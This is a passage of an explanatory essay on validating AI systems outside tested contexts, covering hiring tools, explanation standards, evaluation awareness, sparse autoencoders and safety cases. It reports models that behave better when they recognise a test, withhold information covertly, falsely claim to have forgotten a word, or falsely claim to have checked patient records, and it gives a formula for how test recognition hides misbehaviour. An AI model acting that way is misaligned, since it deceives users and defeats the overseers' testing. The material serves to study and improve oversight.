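
Summing these probabilities over all values of z gives p(o) again, whatever q is, so different assumptions about diligence can fit the same records perfectly. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, where the number of reported cases depends on how many people are infected and what share of infections doctors detect. A report of 1,000 cases could mean 10,000 infections with 10% detected or 2,000 with 50% detected. To choose between them, researchers need other evidence, such as random testing.

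Mukundan and colleagues think that source code and feature attributions are not enough, because they can show which features lowered an applicant's score, but not that those features indicate a lack of integrity or justify rejecting her. The Validity Case would make an employer disclose why it interprets the score as it does, and why its evidence applies to these applicants.

### Moving the hiring tool

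Mukundan and colleagues also include a standard formula that helps show what can go wrong in the second country. Suppose the number of months a person stays is

Y = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ε,

where X₁ is the average length of her earlier jobs in years, X₂ is 1 if she wants a long-term job and 0 if not, and ε covers everything else. The tool does not know X₂. If its developers fit a straight line to X₁ alone, the slope is

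b₁ = β₁ + β₂ Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁).

The last term is the part of the slope that comes from X₂. Cov(X₁, X₂) measures how much X₁ and X₂ vary together, and Var(X₁) measures how much X₁ varies.

Say β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 12. In the first country, people with longer earlier jobs are much more likely to want a long-term job, and the fraction is 0.25. The slope is 1 + 12 × 0.25 = 4 months for each year. In the second country, short jobs are a weaker sign of what people want, and the fraction is 0.05, so the right slope is 1.6 months for each year.

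If the average applicant in the second country stays for 18 months, the tool predicts 18 − 8 = 10 months for an applicant whose earlier jobs were two years shorter than average. The correct slope gives 18 − 3.2 = 14.8 months. An employer that rejected everyone with a prediction below 12 months would reject this applicant by mistake.

An explanation of the tool would show the slope of 4, but would not show that three-quarters of that slope came from something the tool did not measure. An assessor who saw the slope and knew about the contracts could predict that the tool would be too harsh on people with short jobs, but not by how much.

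Under the Validity Case, a new population is a reason to validate the tool again. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish four possible findings, each with its own response:

- The claim has no defensible meaning, so the organisation must rephrase or withdraw it.
- The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, so the organisation must gather more, narrow the use or refrain from relying on the tool.
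- The evidence supports a limited use, so the organisation may use the tool only in that way and must monitor it.
- The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails, so the organisation must stop relying on the claim and reconsider past decisions.

Before any local test, the prediction of how long people will stay falls under the second finding. If the employer discovered the effect of the contracts after rejecting applicants, the prediction would fall under the fourth finding, and the employer would have to reconsider those it had rejected because of the faulty scores.

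The employer could begin with a silent test, but it would have to wait many months to find out how long its hires stayed, and the test would show little about applicants the recruiters rejected. Mukundan and colleagues raise the same problem for models tested only on past employees, and suggest comparing the model with a validated test of how well applicants perform job tasks.

An employer can sometimes act without resolving every doubt. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the same action is justified under all the credible possibilities. With a 12-month limit, the employer would reject the applicant in the example if the slope were 4 but consider her if it were 1.6, so it should not rely on the prediction for her. For an applicant whose earlier jobs were one year shorter than average, the two slopes give 14 and 16.4 months, so the employer would consider her either way.

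The Validity Case uses the same forms of validity as NIST's Playbook. It mainly adds requirements for what must happen when the evidence falls short, whereas NIST only makes suggestions. The Act has legal force and also covers testing, but its duties depend heavily on the purpose the provider states. The Validity Case would make the employer responsible for justifying local use, whatever the provider wrote in its instructions.

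Mukundan and colleagues are right that an attribution does not reveal what a score means, but they understate how useful it is for judging whether evidence applies elsewhere. They ask about populations, workflows, labels and omitted variables, any of which could differ between two countries. Knowing that the hiring tool relies mainly on how long applicants stayed in earlier jobs would help the employer decide which differences to investigate first.

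### Explanations that carry no information

A company might meet a requirement for explanations by adding a list of important features to every output, even if the list reveals almost nothing about how the system would behave outside its validated context. Günther and colleagues proved that several popular explanation methods can give uninformative explanations when a model is flexible enough. Phillips and colleagues partly accept this objection, writing that their first principle, which requires a system to give reasons, sets no standard for the quality of those reasons. A system could satisfy it with reasons that are wrong or unintelligible.

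Phillips and colleagues propose a principle of explanation accuracy, which requires an explanation to reflect how the system works. They distinguish this from the accuracy of the system's decisions, because a system can correctly explain how it reached a wrong answer. But in 2021 researchers were still developing ways to measure explanation accuracy, and Phillips and colleagues allow the measures to vary with the audience and the level of detail.

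An accurate explanation may also be uninformative, since a gradient can be correct for one patient and reveal little about others. NIST later suggested testing explanations for consistency and robustness, which comes closer to addressing this problem because Günther and colleagues found that a guarantee of stability can make gradients informative for some models. However, NIST does not specify how stable an explanation has to be.

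In the EU, the closest thing to a standard for explanations is probably Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. A list of features that did not help them do this would arguably fail the requirement, but the article has no test for whether an explanation helps enough. According to Elia and colleagues, the European Commission has asked for technical standards on ten topics, including transparency and human oversight. These standards could supply a test. Elia and colleagues also propose checkpoints during development, including one where developers score explanations from LIME and SHAP for fidelity and robustness.

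An assessor could go further and apply the standards that Lee and colleagues proposed by asking the provider to predict from the explanation how the system will treat new cases. For the hiring tool, the provider might predict that adding a year to the average length of an applicant's earlier jobs will raise the result by four months, and that changing the reason she left will have no effect. Neither Measure 2.9 nor Article 13 requires this test.

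A provider that passed it would have shown only how the tool scores people, and the Validity Case would still require evidence of what those scores mean in the second country. But companies could also fill in a Validity Case without much thought. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a completed template is no assurance by itself, and they want independent assessors to examine the evidence when the consequences are severe. They accept that nobody has yet shown that this approach would lead to better decisions than existing checks.

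## General-purpose models used in settings nobody tested

Unlike a hiring tool, a large language model has no single purpose. The same model may write software for a bank, translate a contract and answer a patient's question about a medicine, and its developer cannot predict everything customers will ask of it. It therefore has no single validated context. Developers publish results for particular tasks and languages, but many real uses do not closely resemble any of them. US bank regulators left such models out of their 2026 guidance.

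Suppose a hospital wants to use a general-purpose model to answer patients' messages about their medicines. The developer may have tested it on medical exam questions, everyday conversations in English and requests for dangerous advice. Those results are weak evidence of how it will respond to a worried patient who writes in Tagalog about two drugs she has already taken together.

Conversations widen the gap between testing and use. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a paper of 13 November 2026 in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in practice. A model might respond properly at first but give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context. If a patient asks a question and then replies nine times,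 with five plausible replies each time, the conversation can go 5⁹, or about two million, ways. Aviation engineers can list the light, weather and runway surfaces in which a camera system has to work, but nobody has a comparable list for conversations.

### Models that recognise a test

Another difficulty is that some models can detect when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. They looked for it in the model's written reasoning, so they could have missed cases where the model detected a test without mentioning it there.

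Apollo Research and OpenAI also found evidence that recognising a test changed how models behaved. Models were less likely to act covertly, for example by withholding information from the user, when their reasoning treated the situation as a test.

To see how much this could distort a test result, let m be how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use and r the share of tests it recognises. If it never misbehaves in a test it recognises, then

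observed rate = (1 − r) × m.

If m is 1% and r is 20.6%, the tests will show a rate of about 0.8%, which is slightly too low. If r is 95%, they will show 0.05%, or one-twentieth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. As with the source tag on the horse pictures, the model's good results depend on something that will be missing in use, in this case the signs of a test.

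Developers can try to make tests more realistic, but a more capable model may notice smaller clues that it is being tested. They cannot tell from the answers alone whether a model behaved well because it had recognised the test, but they might be able to tell from its internal activity.

### Interpretability as a test set for safety

Machine learning researchers normally check a model on a test set, data they kept out of training. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety" by showing whether a model that appears safe during training will be safe in deployment. The paper adds that this requires the interpretability analysis to hold on data unlike the data used to develop it.

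They worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was then selling to customers, and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates the model's activations x at a given point in a text as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n.

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. During training, the autoencoder adjusts its weights to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

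‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖.

The first term penalises an inaccurate approximation. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with few features, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The approximations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so they may have left out up to 35% of it.

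One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text, but the feature also responded to pictures of the bridge. On average, it was the most active feature for the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. Another feature, for hidden ways into computer systems, responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside.

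Templeton and colleagues also tested whether features affected the model's output. One feature was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to other coding errors, such as division by zero. When the researchers raised its activity on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they lowered it on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the fault. They had interpreted the feature by looking at where it was active, so the effects of changing its activity were a separate test of that interpretation.

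Templeton and colleagues give two reasons for optimism about how well an autoencoder's features work on unfamiliar data. Features responded to images, which were very different from anything in the autoencoder's training data. Features also often responded both to general discussion of something and to specific examples of it. A feature for security weaknesses, for instance, responded to articles about them and to code that contained one. An autoencoder trained on discussions of a danger might therefore help researchers notice the danger itself.

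Images were new to the autoencoder but not to Claude 3 Sonnet, which already accepted them as input and had learned to connect them with words. The image result therefore shows that researchers can sometimes use a feature beyond the data on which they found it, but not what happens when the model itself receives an unfamiliar input. Templeton and colleagues call both observations "very preliminary".

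### What an inactive feature can show

If the hospital wanted to know whether the model might deceive patients, it could ask the developer to check whether features related to deception were active. Templeton and colleagues found several such features, but they warn against concluding much from this, because a model can represent lying without lying, and any wide range of training text will include many stories about betrayal. They write that their work does not show that any feature is useful for safety.

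A feature is specific if the concept is present whenever the feature is active, and sensitive if the feature is active whenever the concept is present. To measure specificity, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples for each of four features. The strongest activations nearly always matched the proposed meaning. Sensitivity was harder to measure because that requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept.

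Sensitivity matters more for the hospital because it wants to treat an inactive deception feature as a sign that the model isn't being deceptive. If the feature is active in only 60% of deceptive answers, it would be inactive for 400 of every 1,000 patients the model deceived.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside critique, objects that naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". It points out that when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues accept that weak activations are less specific, but reply in effect that strong ones have the most influence on the model. That is a fair answer if the purpose is to explain an output, but someone who wants to use the feature as an alarm would still have to choose a threshold and count the false alarms and missed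 cases.

Templeton and colleagues also think they may have found only a small fraction of the model's features, and that finding all of them with their method would take more computing power than training the model did. The text they used to find features included no conversations in the format Claude uses with customers. This could matter a good deal, since Kissane and colleagues later found that an autoencoder trained on web text poorly captured how a small chat model refuses harmful requests.

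One small experiment suggests how features could help. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a model of this type cannot do so. Just before it answered, a feature related to internal conflict was active. When the researchers increased this feature's activity, the model revealed the word and said that it could not forget it. The experiment used a single prompt, and the researchers already knew that the original claim was false. But they had not expected a feature for internal conflict to be involved, so they would probably not have looked for one.

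### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

When an assessor does know what she is looking for, she can use a linear probe instead. Like Epic's first sepsis model, the probe computes a score from a weighted sum, but its inputs are the language model's activations. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and the probe flags any request that scores above a threshold. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels but takes much more computing power to train.

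In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of the two methods for detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including messages from datasets that the researchers had not used for training. Linear probes were almost perfect even on the unfamiliar messages. A classifier based on a single autoencoder feature did much worse. One that combined several features could fit the familiar data but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar data. Further training the autoencoder on conversations narrowed this gap but did not close it.

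The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations rather than on the activations themselves. This probe did worse on unfamiliar messages, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information the task needed. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which covered 113 classification datasets. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simpler methods, even in conditions that should have favoured them, such as very few labelled examples, wrong labels or a change in the inputs.

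Templeton and colleagues had found the opposite in a few case studies. They made each probe by subtracting the model's activations on one or more negative examples from its activations on positive ones. They could not tell what any probe represented by reading the texts that activated it most, and most of the probes failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. But they used only a handful of examples, and they note that the result does not count against probes in general. DeepMind's probes used far more data and were meant to classify messages rather than to change the model's answers.

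An assessor can't assume that a probe will work in her setting just because DeepMind's probe for harmful intent worked elsewhere. The ordinary probe that Huang and colleagues used to predict a model's mistakes failed on reworded questions. Harmful intent may be easier to detect across different kinds of messages than wrong answers.

Later work made better use of sparse autoencoders by using them to discover unknown concepts. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers studied models that began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects after being trained to give wrong advice in one narrow area. With a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature associated with morally dubious characters, and its activity helped distinguish the affected models from normal ones. Nobody had labelled examples for that feature because nobody knew it was relevant. Peng, Movva and colleagues drew the general distinction in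 the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

The hospital could divide the work in the same way. If it worries that the model will claim to have checked a patient's record when it has not, the developer can collect examples and train a probe. An autoencoder might suggest what to test for problems in Tagalog that nobody has thought of, although finding nothing would be weak evidence that there are none.

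### Internal analysis before a release

Developers have begun to look inside models before releasing them. They describe this work in system cards, which report a model's abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include mechanistic interpretability in the assessment of a new model's alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as its developers intend.

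Sonnet 4.5 did better than earlier models on tests of misaligned behaviour, but its outputs often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. To check whether the improvement was real, Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on test prompts at earlier and later stages of training, and found that features related to fake or suspicious content had become more active. They then suppressed the activity associated with recognising a test and ran the tests again.

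Some of these changes made misaligned behaviour more common, so the model had done well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. But such behaviour generally remained no more common than in Anthropic's previous models. The company took this as evidence that much of the improvement was real, and released the model. Anthropic did not treat the internal analysis as sufficient by itself, and also relied on many tests of the model's behaviour.

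Suppressing the model's awareness is an attempt to lower r in the formula above and observe m more directly. This is a good use of interpretability because researchers could not have answered the question with tests alone. But they may suppress only part of the awareness, which would leave the observed rate too low. Altering a model's activations may also cause bad behaviour that would never occur in use, just as a classifier may react to the editing of a picture rather than to the missing tag.

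Outside specialists may do more of this work in future. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers to use in making improvements. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns, but a hospital choosing a model may find little there about its own patients.

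### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic's *safety cases*, a set of sketches of such arguments, adopts the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which likewise refers to a given application in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats a system as safe enough if it does not pose unacceptable risk.

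These definitions specify a particular use to assess, which a general-purpose model otherwise lacks. A developer might argue that its model is safe to release to the public, while the hospital would need an argument that the model is safe for answering its patients' questions about medicines. Evidence for the first claim might do little to support the second.

Anthropic considers it probably infeasible to guarantee a system's safety mathematically. It suggests that a safety case should instead be clear and checkable, and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what such an argument could look like for a model trained through debate, in which AI systems argue and a judge rewards the better case. A developer would have to defend four claims:

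- Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium, where neither side could gain much by arguing differently.
- At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate will not rise above a limit, ε, during deployment, while the system continues to learn.
- The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes if its error rate is ε.

The argument also depends on people rewarding correct answers reliably enough on the relevant questions. For the hospital, those would include questions about medicines in every language its patients use.

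The last claim depends heavily on the application. If the hospital receives 100,000 messages a month and ε is 1 in 10,000, it should expect up to ten wrong answers a month. That may be acceptable for questions about opening hours, but a single wrong answer about a blood thinner could kill someone. The hospital would need a much lower error rate or a pharmacist to check those answers.

### What an interpretability claim would have to show

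The most ambitious use of interpretability would be to support what the online guide *Safety Cases* calls an understanding safety case, in which researchers analyse the finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. According to the guide, progress in interpretability could eventually make this possible. Nobody could make that argument about Claude 3 Sonnet, because the best-known attempt to interpret it missed millions of features and left a large part of the activations unexplained.

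Suppose a developer tells a hospital that a probe, which monitors the model's internal activations, catches 95% of the cases where the model falsely claims to have checked a patient's record. If the model writes 100,000 messages a month and makes this false claim in 1 of every 1,000, the probe will miss five of the 100 false claims. If the probe catches only 60% of them in the hospital's own messages, it will miss 40. The hospital therefore needs the detection rate for its own patients, languages and record system.

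By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300 known false claims, all of them caught, to show with 95% confidence that the probe misses fewer than 1%. At 100 a month, the hospital would produce that many in three months, but staff would have to find them by checking messages against the records. The developer could instead prompt the model to make false claims. But a model following an instruction to lie may differ internally from one that makes the same false claim unprompted, so the probe might catch the prompted claims and still miss real ones.

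The case would also have to cover false alarms. If the probe wrongly flags 1% of the other messages, staff will have to check about 1,000 of them a month to find at most 100 real problems, which is manageable for a large hospital but perhaps not for a small clinic. The developer would also have to repeat the measurements whenever it updated the model.

An explanation of the probe matters most when the hospital cannot measure the probe's detection rate locally. If the developer can show that the probe responds to something the model must compute to make the false claim, and that this computation is the same in English and Tagalog, the hospital has some reason to expect the English results to carry over to Tagalog. Huang and colleagues found that causal features of this kind often kept their predictive value on reworded prompts. But Templeton and colleagues note that a feature's effects may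 differ from what its activity suggests, so the developer would have to test both the activity and the effects.

Interpretability can also weaken a safety case, which takes less evidence than supporting one. A case based on tests relies on the assumption that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. If researchers find that features representing artificial situations are active throughout the tests and inactive in ordinary conversations, the developer has good reason to doubt that assumption, even if the researchers cannot explain much else about the model.

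### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

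According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds for blocking. They also advise against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, since the model might then learn to write reasoning that earns a better grade. This helps keep written reasoning useful as a sign that a model recognises a test. A threshold based only on written reasoning would still miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that it does. Analysis of the model's internals, like that used by Anthropic for Sonnet 4.5, could help detect those cases.

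The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, so they do not directly address the hospital's problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Transluce, another of the four outside assessors, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests and receive safety case documentation, but thezvi reports that Transluce will not be able to share results about internal-only models publicly.

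A developer's safety case can at best support a general claim about release, so the hospital would have to build the rest of the argument itself. Narrowing the use would make this much easier. If the model answers questions about only the 40 medicines the hospital prescribes most often, in two languages, and passes everything else to a pharmacist, staff can write test conversations for each medicine in each language. Writing 60 for each combination would produce 4,800 conversations. The hospital could draw many of them from real patient messages, which would also give the model fewer signs that it was in a test.
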